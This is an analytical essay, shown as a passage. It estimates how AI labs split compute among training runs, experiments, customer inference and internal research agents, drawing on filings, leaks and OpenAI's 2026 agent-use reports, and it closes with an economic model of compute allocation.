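But $3.77 billion is also more than the $2.65 billion listed in the audited accounts as "cost of revenue", where companies normally record the cost of serving customers. OpenAI may have recorded some inference under other headings, such as marketing for free users or research for its own staff. OpenAI's 2025 accounts list Microsoft's charges under research, marketing and administration as well as cost of revenue. Alternatively, the leaked documents and the accounts may count different things. The Azure leak also lists Microsoft's 20% share of OpenAI's revenue, which implies revenue of at least $2.47 billion for 2024, well short of the audited $3.7 billion. Zitron could not reconcile the leaked figures with earlier reports either.

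A popular version of the finding, from Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, is that "Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments". On the original figures, development other than final runs took $4.5 billion of $6.8 billion, or 66%. If development compute was $4 billion and inference was $3.77 billion, the share falls to about 45%. Given the leaks, it is still true that most *development* compute went to something other than final runs, but the claim about all compute may not be. "Experiments" is also a loose name for everything in development except final runs, since that includes synthetic data and whatever else OpenAI's researchers ran.

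### Inference at Microsoft

In 2024, Microsoft rented chips to OpenAI and also licensed OpenAI's models for its own products, such as the Copilot assistant and an Azure service that sells access to the models. Epoch AI presumes that the $1.8 billion leaves out the inference for these products. It thinks this inference was significant but perhaps smaller than OpenAI's own, because OpenAI's products reportedly brought in more revenue than Microsoft's equivalents.

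Leaving out the compute Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models is reasonable for describing how OpenAI divided its own compute, but it raises the ratio of internal to external inference. If OpenAI spent $0.1 billion on internal inference and $1.8 billion on inference for customers, while Microsoft spent another $0.9 billion serving the same models, the ratio would be 0.056 on OpenAI's compute alone and 0.037 with Microsoft's included. If customers then moved from Microsoft's service to OpenAI's, OpenAI's ratio would fall even though its researchers' use of AI had not changed.

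### Where the internal inference went

The $0.1 billion in that example is invented because none of the reports gives a figure for internal inference. OpenAI may have counted its researchers' use of models as research compute, in which case Epoch AI's method puts it in the remainder with ablations and failed runs. Or OpenAI may have included it in the $1.8 billion along with customers' use, in which case it looks like service to customers.

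Coding agents probably used little compute in 2024, before they were in daily use at OpenAI. The estimate is therefore a useful rough baseline for the company's compute before agents could have used much of it. But repeating the estimate for a later year would not show how much compute agents used. Suppose agents used $500 million of compute that had previously gone to experiments, and all the other figures stayed the same. Development compute would still be $5 billion, with 10% going to final runs and $4.5 billion remaining.

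Growth in the total wouldn't show how much compute the agents use either. Switching between a one-year and a three-year amortisation schedule changes the estimate of development compute by $2 billion, four times what the agents use in this example. A more precise total would narrow that range but still combine the agents' inference with the experiments. To separate them, an outsider would need a figure for the agents alone, such as the number of tokens they generate or the hours they run.

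## What filings and other public sources show across companies

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI covers only one year and relies on leaked spending figures. In early January 2026, two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong and disclosed what they had spent on development compute. Both companies publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of the final training runs and check whether the pattern at OpenAI held elsewhere.

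### MiniMax and Z.ai

Neither company's listing documents covered all of 2025, so Denain and Wu used the latest twelve months available. These ran from October 2024 to September 2025 for MiniMax and from July 2024 to June 2025 for Z.ai. As in the OpenAI estimate, they compared each company's spending with the models it released in the twelve-month period starting one quarter later, which was calendar year 2025 for MiniMax and October 2024 to September 2025 for Z.ai.

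They converted each model's training compute into dollars with the same formula as before, but ran the calculation 50,000 times. Each run used a random utilisation and price per chip-hour, mostly from within the ranges given earlier (15–35% for pre-training and $1.50–$3.00). Where a developer had published too little to determine a model's training compute, each run used a random value for that as well. The spread of the 50,000 results shows how uncertain the estimate is.

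Each draw applies the same utilisation and the same price to every model, because Denain and Wu think both depend mostly on the market and the period, not on the particular model. If they had drawn separate values for each model, high and low errors would have partly cancelled and the result would have looked more certain than it is. With shared values, uncertainty about utilisation and price alone gives a 90% range from about half to about twice the central estimate.

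| Company | Development compute | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs | Other development spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $7.10 |

OpenAI spent 23 times as much as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax, but it seems fairly safe to conclude that all three spent most of the money on something other than the final training runs of released models. The exact percentages are uncertain, and the two Chinese companies' figures have different weaknesses.

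MiniMax rents all its development compute from cloud companies, but Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment. Z.ai's $216 million total omits that equipment because it covers only fees to outside providers. If the equipment added 20% to the total, the final runs' share would fall from 12.3% to about 10%. Denain and Wu think that most of Z.ai's development runs on rented chips, so the correction is probably small.

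The share of MiniMax's development compute that went to final training runs is uncertain because of one video model, Hailuo 02. Its training compute isn't public, and its estimated cost has a median of $18 million and a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the final runs' share is 12.2%, or about $17 million. Adding Hailuo 02 back raises the share to 16% at the bottom of its cost range, which is close to Z.ai's share, and to 48% at the top.

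Denain and Wu find $18 million reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training the models that earn more. But revenue is a weak guide to training spending. In the previous section's estimate, GPT-4.5 took about four-fifths of OpenAI's spending on final training runs, though GPT-4o was the company's main product for most of that year.

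The 12.2% is also too low for MiniMax's other models, because it leaves out Hailuo's final run but includes all the experiments that led up to it. If Hailuo took a third of MiniMax's development compute, in line with its share of revenue, final runs would be about 18% of the compute for the other models.

### Do followers need fewer experiments?

MiniMax may put a higher share of its compute into final runs because it is some way behind the frontier. A company at the frontier must run experiments to find out which of many plausible ideas work at scale. Followers can learn much of this from the leader, skip many of the experiments, and put more of their compute into final runs. If this explanation is right, followers should have a higher share for final runs than leaders do.

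Denain and Wu describe several ways the knowledge could spread. Researchers publish papers and repeat rumours. A competitor can study a model's behaviour and work out how its developer built it, or train on the model's output. Sometimes just knowing that something can be done is enough. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to use in training, which fits both the hypothesis and MiniMax's high share. Z.ai fits less well, because it was also behind the frontier but its share is close to OpenAI's. Its model GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but this is very weak evidence that Z.ai learned from Claude too, since a model could pick up that habit from AI-written text on the web.

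Three companies are too few to settle the matter, and Denain and Wu don't claim otherwise. The ranges overlap heavily. Even without Hailuo, MiniMax's runs from 6.4% to 23.5%, which includes the central estimates for the other two. MiniMax and Z.ai rented similar chips in the same market, so some of the error would affect both alike, and the comparison between them is a little more reliable than the ranges imply. But both companies are followers. The figure for OpenAI, the only leader, comes from an earlier year and a different kind of document, and it would have been about 2% if GPT-4.5 had come out one quarter later.

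The share of spending that goes to final runs may also be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a leader spends $90 on experiments for every $10 on final runs. A follower that learns which experiments to skip might spend only $45 on experiments. If it also learns how to train the final model for half the price, it spends $5 on final runs. Its total spending is half the leader's, but the share is still 10%. Tracking one company's spending as it caught up with the frontier would be better evidence, especially alongside the compute that each new model needed.

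### What the American filings add

Denain and Wu hoped that listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would provide more data. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, filed its prospectus in May 2026 and listed in June. On 26 October, Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. OpenAI will probably list in 2027, according to Parekh's *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

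The main figure in Anthropic's filing is its "compute and infrastructure" expense, which reached $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Anthropic compares this expense with its revenue in a measure it calls "compute efficiency". Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) puts the measure at a little under 0.7 for the last quarter of 2025 and 2.08 for the second quarter of 2026. The figures for other quarters can be calculated from the published totals and ratios.

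| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | $0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | $1.39 billion | $0.57 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.8 billion | $9.8 billion | $1.72 |

The expense includes spending beyond serving customers' requests, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, so the last column is not a profit margin on serving customers. Anthropic writes in the filing that it needs compute to "develop, train, improve, and deploy frontier models" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Denain and Wu could do their calculation because MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their development compute separately, and Anthropic's broader expense can't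 substitute for that figure.

Anthropic's contracts for future capacity don't show how it divides its compute either. Forlini adds up commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion, but a company that reserves chips for 2028 can wait until then to decide what to run on them. Anthropic has also built software that moves its workloads between Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at different cloud companies, so even a list of the chips it rents would be a poor guide to how it uses them.

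SpaceX's AI segment combines still more, since it includes advertising and subscriptions on the social network X as well as xAI. The segment lost $6.4 billion in 2025, which Tunguz, a venture capitalist, attributes to building data centres and training the Grok models. The loss doesn't measure spending on compute, because it is all the segment's costs minus its revenue, including X's advertising income. SpaceX describes its hardware in the filing as a "gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". But *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) reports that the two Colossus sites in Memphis, which together provide about a gigawatt of power, run Grok for users as well as training it. According to the newsletter theinnovationattorney, SpaceX didn't disclose how heavily it uses this capacity or what it earns from selling access to xAI's models.

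SpaceX, which makes Grok, also rents chips to a competitor. Anthropic is paying it $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the Colossus sites, under a contract that runs to May 2029. SpaceX's accounts therefore include the construction costs of hardware that Anthropic may be using to serve Claude's customers or run experiments.

Accounting rules also determine where inference appears, and they differ between companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their cloud services. Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales and records all the revenue, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI did not pay for the compute when Microsoft sold access to its models, and before 2026 it recorded only its 20% share of the revenue. Epoch AI estimates that inference for Claude on the three clouds made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. The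 two companies' inference figures are therefore not directly comparable, because only Anthropic's includes customers who buy access through another company's cloud.

OpenAI's gross margin depends on how it classifies the inference for free users. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) cite reports that OpenAI spent over $8 billion on inference in 2025, about $4.5 billion of it on paying users. They think OpenAI recorded the inference for free users under sales and marketing, at least in the first half of the year. On revenue of $13.1 billion, the gross margin is about 33% if all inference counts as a cost of revenue, and about 66% if only paying users' inference does. Someone who estimated inference spending from the 66% margin without knowing that it leaves out free users would miss around $4 billion.

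### How much compute each company has

In its September 2026 release, Epoch AI's AI Chip Users project estimates total compute for five developers at the end of 2025. It counts the chips each developer uses, whoever owns them, and converts them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s by comparing peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Main evidence |
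|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own disclosure of power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, less other uses |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI memo on Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, less other uses |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | The size of its data centres |

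The estimate for OpenAI starts from the power capacity of its data centres, which the company disclosed was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. An H100 with its share of the surrounding equipment draws about 1,450 watts, so 1.9 gigawatts could power 1.3 million of them. But newer chips do more with the same power: a GB200 draws about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI assumes that each year's new capacity contained the same mix of chips as Nvidia was selling at about that time, which raises the estimate to the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million. The two methods are further apart for 2024, with 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

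The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because the power figure of 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo to investors by OpenAI, which might have reasons to overstate or understate a rival's size. The memo puts Anthropic's capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025, $6.8 billion, was only 42% of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right if most of Anthropic's chips arrived late in the year, or if it paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. Epoch AI examined two Amazon sites that seem to serve Anthropic and together have the equivalent of 500,000 to 700,000 H100s. The other chips that Anthropic rents could plausibly bring its total above a million H100 equivalents.

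Google's and Meta's purchases of compute are well known, but how they use it is not. Google owned roughly five million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, about three times what DeepMind probably used. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) bases its estimate for DeepMind on Google's statement that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. That half includes outside companies' workloads and inference for businesses that pay to use Gemini, Google's main AI model. The other half includes DeepMind's research and largely unrelated recommendation systems. This is the only split Google has published, and it does not separate AI development from serving customers. Meta likewise uses its chips for both its AI laboratory and the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

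A company can give development a smaller share of its compute and still give it more chips, as OpenAI appears to have done in 2025. OpenAI's compute grew from about 386,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between development and inference, after a year in which development took more. If its chips were divided in the same proportions as its spending, with 74% for development in 2024 and 50% in 2025, development would have had about 285,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 and 870,000 at the end of 2025, or about three times as many.

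### Whether the balance has moved towards customers

OpenAI's division of compute has probably shifted, though how much depends on which figure for 2024 is right. Its spending on development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues use the reported gross margin of 33% to estimate that inference cost $8.8 billion in 2025. Subtracting that from the cloud bill of $16.3 billion would leave $7.5 billion for development, somewhat below the projection.

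The previous section gave two conflicting figures for inference in 2024. Sevilla and colleagues cite a third from The Information, $2.4 billion, which includes hosting.

| Year and source of the figures | Development | Inference | Share for inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, investor documents | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| 2024, The Information's figure for inference | $5 billion | $2.4 billion | 32% |
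| 2024, Azure leak and the lower estimate of development | $4 billion | $3.77 billion | 49% |
| 2025, projected development | $9 billion | $8.8 billion | 49% |
| 2025, cloud bill less inference | $7.5 billion | $8.8 billion | 54% |

According to the investor documents, inference rose from about a quarter of OpenAI's compute to about half in a single year. The combination of sources least favourable to that finding shows almost no change, but it compares a leaked cloud bill for 2024 with a 2025 figure that someone calculated from a profit margin, so I give it less weight than the others.

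 It mixes two ways of counting, and a change in method can look like a change in spending or hide one.

The only figure for 2026 is the total, about $50 billion, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave in testimony, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI would spend less on development than the $9 billion projected for 2025 only if development fell below 18% of that total. Its spending on research could therefore grow substantially even if a larger share of the total went to serving customers.

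At Anthropic the starting point is clearer. It reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, and Epoch AI infers another $2.7 billion for inference from revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%. Inference was then 40% of the compute. The same reasoning gives a formula for later quarters, provided that inference compute is the only cost in the margin:

inference share of compute = (1 − gross margin) × revenue ÷ compute expense.

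For 2025 this is 0.6 × 4.5 ÷ 6.8, or 40%. In the second quarter of 2026 revenue was 2.08 times the compute expense, and a margin of 40% would put inference at 125% of all compute, which is impossible. The margin must have risen to at least 52%, even if Anthropic did no development at all. Higher margins give these results:

| Quarter | Share for inference at a 60% margin | At 70% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
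| Q2 2026 | 83% | 62% | 42% |
| Q3 2026 | 69% | 52% | 34% |

Inference could have stayed at 40% of compute in the second quarter only if the margin had doubled to 81%. That is just above the 60–80% that Sevilla and colleagues give as typical for software companies, whose products cost far less to run than a large AI model. So the share of Anthropic's compute that served customers very likely rose between 2025 and mid-2026. Its development spending need not have fallen, because at a 70% margin about $2.1 billion of the second quarter's compute would have gone to development, twice the quarterly average for 2025.

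Higher prices may explain some of the apparent partial move back in the third quarter. Sacra reports that Anthropic attributed the lower ratio mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. If a quarter of that sum was a premium over the usual price, the ratio at normal prices would have been almost 2.0 instead of 1.72, and most of the apparent move would disappear.

Denain and Wu have only one twelve-month window of data for each of MiniMax and Z.ai, and the totals for Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI don't separate development from serving customers. The evidence for a shift in compute towards serving customers therefore comes from two companies, both of whose revenues were growing very fast.

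Like the 2024 estimate, it does not show what happened to internal inference. Every public source combines internal inference with another category, though not always the same one.

| Kind of source | What it reveals | What it leaves merged |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong listing documents (MiniMax, Z.ai) | Spending on development compute | Final runs, experiments, synthetic data and any inference for research agents; Z.ai's figure omits its own hardware |
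| American listing documents (Anthropic, SpaceX) | Anthropic's total compute expense by quarter; the profit or loss of SpaceX's AI segment | Development and service to customers; at SpaceX, also advertising and subscriptions |
| Investor leaks and leaked accounts (OpenAI, Anthropic) | A rough yearly division between development and inference | Internal inference with one side or the other; free users' inference possibly with marketing |
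| Power capacity (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Total compute at a given date, whoever owns the chips | Every use of the chips |
| Chip purchases (Google, Meta, SpaceX) | The compute that the parent company owns | Every use by the AI laboratory, plus the parent's other products and chips rented to outsiders |

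## Measuring the compute that AI agents use in research

In autumn 2026 OpenAI published separate figures for its research agents. The filings and leaks had always combined these with some other use of compute. The September report has data up to mid-August, and the November report covers October. The figures are in dollars, running time and tokens, so calculating the agents' share of the company's compute requires a conversion and several assumptions.

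### OpenAI's figures for August and October

In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI calculates these sums at API prices, the list prices it charges outside developers. According to the same report, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or about 25 hours, for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

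By October the median was $2,400 a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Agents averaged 5.7 agent-workdays a day per researcher, an elevenfold increase from about half an agent-workday. More than two-thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. In the September report, such peaks included subagents, which are started by other agents, so four agents could all be working on one request.

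| Measure | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median use per researcher per day, at list price | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Heavy use per researcher per day, at list price | over $7,000 (90th percentile) | $23,000 ("top researchers") |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |

The $23,000 is Udinmwen's figure for top researchers and is probably the 90th percentile again. If the 90th percentile had grown as fast as the median since August, it would have reached $28,000, which is fairly close.

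The median quadrupled in about two months, which fits Emberson's estimate that agent use at OpenAI was doubling roughly every month. That estimate describes only the latest stretch, because Emberson fitted a growth curve whose rate can change at certain dates, but growth had been about that fast for some time. Tunguz reads the median for late March off OpenAI's chart as $14 a day, and rising from $14 to $600 by mid-August means doubling about every 26 days. Token use grew at a similar rate over an earlier period. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the median active user in research produced 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, which means doubling about every five weeks.

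### Who counts as a researcher, and what use is missing

OpenAI calls every member of its research organisation a "researcher", including people who build research infrastructure, manage projects or support the work in other ways. A company that counted only the people who design and run experiments could report higher use per person without using more compute. For example, if a fifth of OpenAI's research organisation never used an agent, average use among everyone else would be 25% higher than the average for the whole organisation.

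The September report also says that its figures cover most but not all use of coding agents, because the tools change quickly. The figures leave out ordinary chat with a model too, but this omission is trivial because, by June, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was producing 99.8% of the output tokens that staff generated each week.

Agents in other departments are a larger omission. The median user in engineering produced 27 times as many tokens in June as in November, and the median user in customer support produced 32 times as many. Lawyers and recruiters had also moved most of their use to Codex by about April. All of this is internal inference, but little of it is AI research. The research organisation's figures therefore understate internal inference and are closer to a measure of research automation. They still leave out engineers elsewhere in the company whose work speeds up research.

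The dollar figures also leave out the compute for experiments that agents launch, because they count only inference.

### What kinds of work the tokens go to

OpenAI also sorted its agents' tokens by type of work, using a taxonomy from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases. The taxonomy was inspired by O*NET, a long-standing system for classifying occupations.

| Phase | What it includes |
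|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, and where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, and other people's work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions |

In January most of the tokens went to code for research and infrastructure. Every category had grown by August, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs. OpenAI has some independent evidence for the growth in technical help. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding the sessions.

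High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output tokens in August. OpenAI says that people set its research priorities, but the small fraction is weak evidence of that, because plans are short. Suppose an agent chooses the next experiment and explains its choice in 2,000 tokens, then writes and debugs the code in 500,000. Planning would be about 0.4% of its output, even though the agent made the decision.

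Output tokens also understate work in which agents mostly read. An agent monitoring a training run may read thousands of lines of logs, which takes compute, and then write only "no problems". OpenAI engineer Peter Steinberger ran 100 copies of Codex for 30 days, and they used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests, according to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*. That is about 79,000 tokens per request, far more than a model normally writes at once, so most of them were probably input. A breakdown of output tokens could therefore differ a lot from a breakdown of compute, giving too small a share to monitoring and analysis and too large a share to coding.

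### Why the median misleads

To get the agents' share of OpenAI's compute, we need their total use, which is the number of researchers times the *mean* use per researcher. OpenAI's reports give the median, which is far below the mean when a few people use most of the inference.

The 90th percentile makes it possible to estimate the mean. Suppose that spending per researcher follows a log-normal distribution, like the inputs to GPT-4.5's cost. Its spread, σ, follows from the distance between the median and the 90th percentile, which is 1.28 standard deviations above the middle of a bell curve:

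σ = ln(7,000 ÷ 600) ÷ 1.28 = 1.92

mean = 600 × e^(σ² ÷ 2) ≈ $3,800 a day

The mean is more than six times the median. On this curve, the top 10% of researchers account for about 74% of the spending, and the top 1% for about a third.

The fitted curve is least reliable at its far end, where OpenAI has published no data. It puts the 99th percentile at about $52,000 a day. Steinberger's agents cost $1.3 million in a month, or $43,000 a day, and that was unusual enough to make the news. It therefore seems doubtful that one researcher in a hundred was spending more than this in August. If nobody spent more than $50,000 a day, the mean would be about $3,000.

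Calculating a lower limit for the mean doesn't require a curve. The top tenth of researchers spent at least $7,000 each and the next four-tenths at least $600 each. Even if the bottom half spent nothing, the mean was at least 0.1 × 7,000 + 0.4 × 600 = $940. So the mean in August was at least $940 and probably not much above $3,800.

The same steps for October, with $23,000 as the 90th percentile, give a mean of about $11,400 and a lower limit of $3,260. If $23,000 were instead the 99th percentile, the mean would be about $3,800, no higher than in August. That seems unlikely, because the median had quadrupled.

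### From spending per person to a share of compute

The conversion is

share of compute = researchers × mean daily spending × working days × (cost ÷ list price) ÷ total compute spending.

The September report doesn't give the number of people in the research organisation, so the calculation below is for every 1,000 researchers, and the result scales in proportion. It assumes 250 working days a year. The result would be higher if agents also ran at weekends, and 46% higher if they ran as much on every day of the year.

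The ratio of cost to list price corrects for the profit margin in what customers pay. Epoch AI's documentation on chip users considers gross margins of 40–80% for Anthropic, which would put the cost of serving a model at 20–60% of the price. OpenAI's reported margin of about 66%, which leaves out free users, implies a cost of about 34% of the price. A ratio of 0.4 is a reasonable middle value. It could be too high if large customers usually pay less than list price, because the cost would then be a smaller share of the list price. Researchers may also use models that OpenAI hasn't released, which have no list price, so one has to be assumed.

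OpenAI's $50 billion total for 2026 needs a small adjustment because its spending rises during the year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth at about threefold a year. At that pace, the total corresponds to an annual rate of about $54 billion in mid-August and $65 billion in mid-October.

| Month and case | Mean spending per day, at list price | Cost ÷ list price | Yearly cost per 1,000 researchers | Share of OpenAI's compute |
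|---|---|---|---|---|
| August, low | $940 | 0.2 | $47 million | 0.1% |
| August, central | $3,800 | 0.4 | $380 million | 0.7% |
| August, high | $3,800 | 0.6 | $570 million | 1.1% |
| October, low | $3,260 | 0.2 | $163 million | 0.3% |
| October, central | $11,400 | 0.4 | $1.14 billion | 1.8% |
| October, high | $11,400 | 0.6 | $1.71 billion | 2.6% |

Anyone who used the August median of $600 in place of the mean would get 0.1% in the central case instead of 0.7%.

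With 3,000 researchers, the central estimate for October would be about 5% and the high estimate about 8%. So unless the research organisation is much larger, its agents used a small part of OpenAI's compute that month. The estimate of growth since August is more reliable than the estimate of the share itself, because the number of researchers and the ratio of cost to list price probably changed little in two months, so errors in them would mostly cancel. In the central case, the share in October was 2.5 times the share in August.

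The internal-to-external ratio would have grown by the same factor if the share of compute that serves customers didn't change. If that share was half, roughly as in 2025, the ratio for research agents was about 0.014 per 1,000 researchers in August and 0.035 in October.

Growth this fast can't last long. If agent use kept doubling every month while total compute tripled each year, agents working for 1,000 researchers would use more than half of OpenAI's compute by about April 2027. Growth will have to slow well before then or come from models that need much less compute per token.

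### Comparing agents with salaries

In its November report, OpenAI also compares agent use with the cost of human labour. The result of such a comparison depends heavily on which average and which price one uses. These are the October figures over a year of 250 working days:

| | At list price | At 40% of list price |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | $0.60 million | $0.24 million |
| Mean per researcher | $2.85 million | $1.14 million |

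Suppose, for illustration, that each researcher receives $1 million a year in pay and stock. The median researcher's agents then cost a quarter as much as the researcher, or more than half as much at list price. In the same data, the mean cost of a researcher's agents is slightly more than the cost of the researcher, or nearly three times as much at list price.

The mean is the right average for a company's budget, because multiplying it by the count gives the total. The right price is less clear, because it depends on whether OpenAI has spare chips. If it does, an hour of internal inference costs it only the rent on the chips. If it is turning customers away for lack of chips, that hour costs it the revenue it could have earned, so the list price is closer to the real cost.

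The November report also includes a survey on what agents are worth to the people who use them. The median of the 101 respondents would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, according to The Rundown AI. If a team of ten is just willing to make this trade, six people with agents are worth as much as ten without, so the agents replace four people. At October's average, six researchers' agents run for about 34 agent-workdays each day. Eight or nine agent-workdays would therefore replace one day of a colleague's work.

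That figure is very rough. It relies on a hypothetical question, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. It also assumes that four people contribute exactly four-tenths of what a team of ten does. But it is still a reason not to count 5.7 agent-workdays as 5.7 extra colleagues.

### Why hours and dollars are poor measures of research

The two measures give different growth rates for agent use. Between mid-August and October, median spending quadrupled and the estimated mean tripled, but running time per researcher rose by only 84%. The estimated mean cost of an hour of agent time therefore rose from about $150 to $250. Researchers may have switched to more expensive models, their agents may have used more tokens per hour, or the log-normal curve may fit one month better than the other. We could not infer from any of these explanations how much more research the agents did.

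A change of speed can even move running time and spending in opposite directions. OpenAI offers a "Fast mode" for its model GPT-5.6 Sol that costs twice as much, runs up to 2.5 times as fast, and is no more intelligent. A job that takes an agent ten hours and costs $100 could take four hours and cost $200 in Fast mode. daily.dev reports that Steinberger's $1.3 million bill would have been about $300,000 without Fast mode.

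Price changes have a similar effect. OpenAI has cut the list price of a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%. If a researcher's agents ran entirely on Luna, the researcher's recorded spending would have fallen by 80% with no change in the work. Moving those agents to the larger GPT-5.6 Terra, which costs ten times as much per token, would have raised recorded spending tenfold. Some of that increase would reflect greater compute use, because a larger model uses more compute per token, but list prices needn't follow compute closely. OpenAI could remove the effect of price cuts by valuing every month's tokens at one fixed set of prices, as economists do when they adjust output for inflation.

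Running time is also hard to interpret. An agent that never stops provides three eight-hour workdays a day, so a ratio of 3.1 could mean that every researcher keeps one agent running around the clock, or that a few people run hundreds while most run none. If an agent launches a test and waits two hours for the result, those hours may count as work, depending on how the company measures running time. The ratio also assumes that researchers work a standard eight-hour day. If they worked ten hours, agents would have run for 2.5 hours per human hour in August instead of 3.1.

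The hours also include failed attempts. Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that the figure measures running time, not discoveries, successful experiments or better models. Tunguz compares the agents to a second and third factory shift that produce a lot of scrap, and thinks the main question is when those shifts will start to produce more than the first.

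Measures of use are also easy to inflate once people care about them. In April, Meta introduced an internal leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that shows how many tokens each team consumes. A team can rise on such a leaderboard by running more agents. OpenAI's researchers have little reason to limit their use of the company's models, because the company doesn't cap it. The Next Web objects that both Meta's leaderboard and OpenAI's figures measure inputs rather than the value of the output.

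Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much of AI research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company allocates its compute. By the first measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by the time they would take a person, so an agent doesn't score higher for being slow, expensive or repetitive. But the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings, which may overstate its contribution.

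In the same month, OpenAI's research organisation had 3.1 agent-workdays of running time for each human workday, so agents accounted for 76% of all the hours worked there. The gap between 26% and 76% may partly reflect how much of their research the two companies have automated. Much of it probably comes from the difference in definitions, because an agent adds to the 76% whenever it is running but to the 26% only when it completes most of a task.

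## How the split should change as research is automated

Chan and colleagues expect compute to shift towards internal inference, and a simple economic model supports this, at least for the early stages of automation. But agents and experiments compete for the same chips, and a company that gave all its chips to agents would have none left to test their ideas. The model therefore also implies that the agents' share can fall later, when agents do most of the research.

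### How a company would divide its chips

Suppose research has two inputs. One is experiments, which use E units of compute. The other is research labour, A, which covers everything from thinking of ideas to writing code and reading results. People supply H units of labour. Agents can do the same work, but each unit of their labour costs p units of compute. A company with C units of compute for research then has the budget

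E + p × (A − H) = C.

As models become cheaper to run or better at research, p falls. How the company responds depends on how well labour can replace experiments, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, the company uses about σ% more labour per experiment. At an elasticity of 0, research requires labour and experiments in fixed proportions, so extra labour is useless without extra experiments. At a high elasticity, careful thought can replace most experiments.

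The standard formula for research output R, with equal weights on the two inputs, is

R = [½ × E^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × A^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)).

One unit of compute buys either one unit of experiments or 1/p units of agent labour. The company gets the most research when both purchases would add the same amount to R, which happens when

E ÷ A = p^σ.

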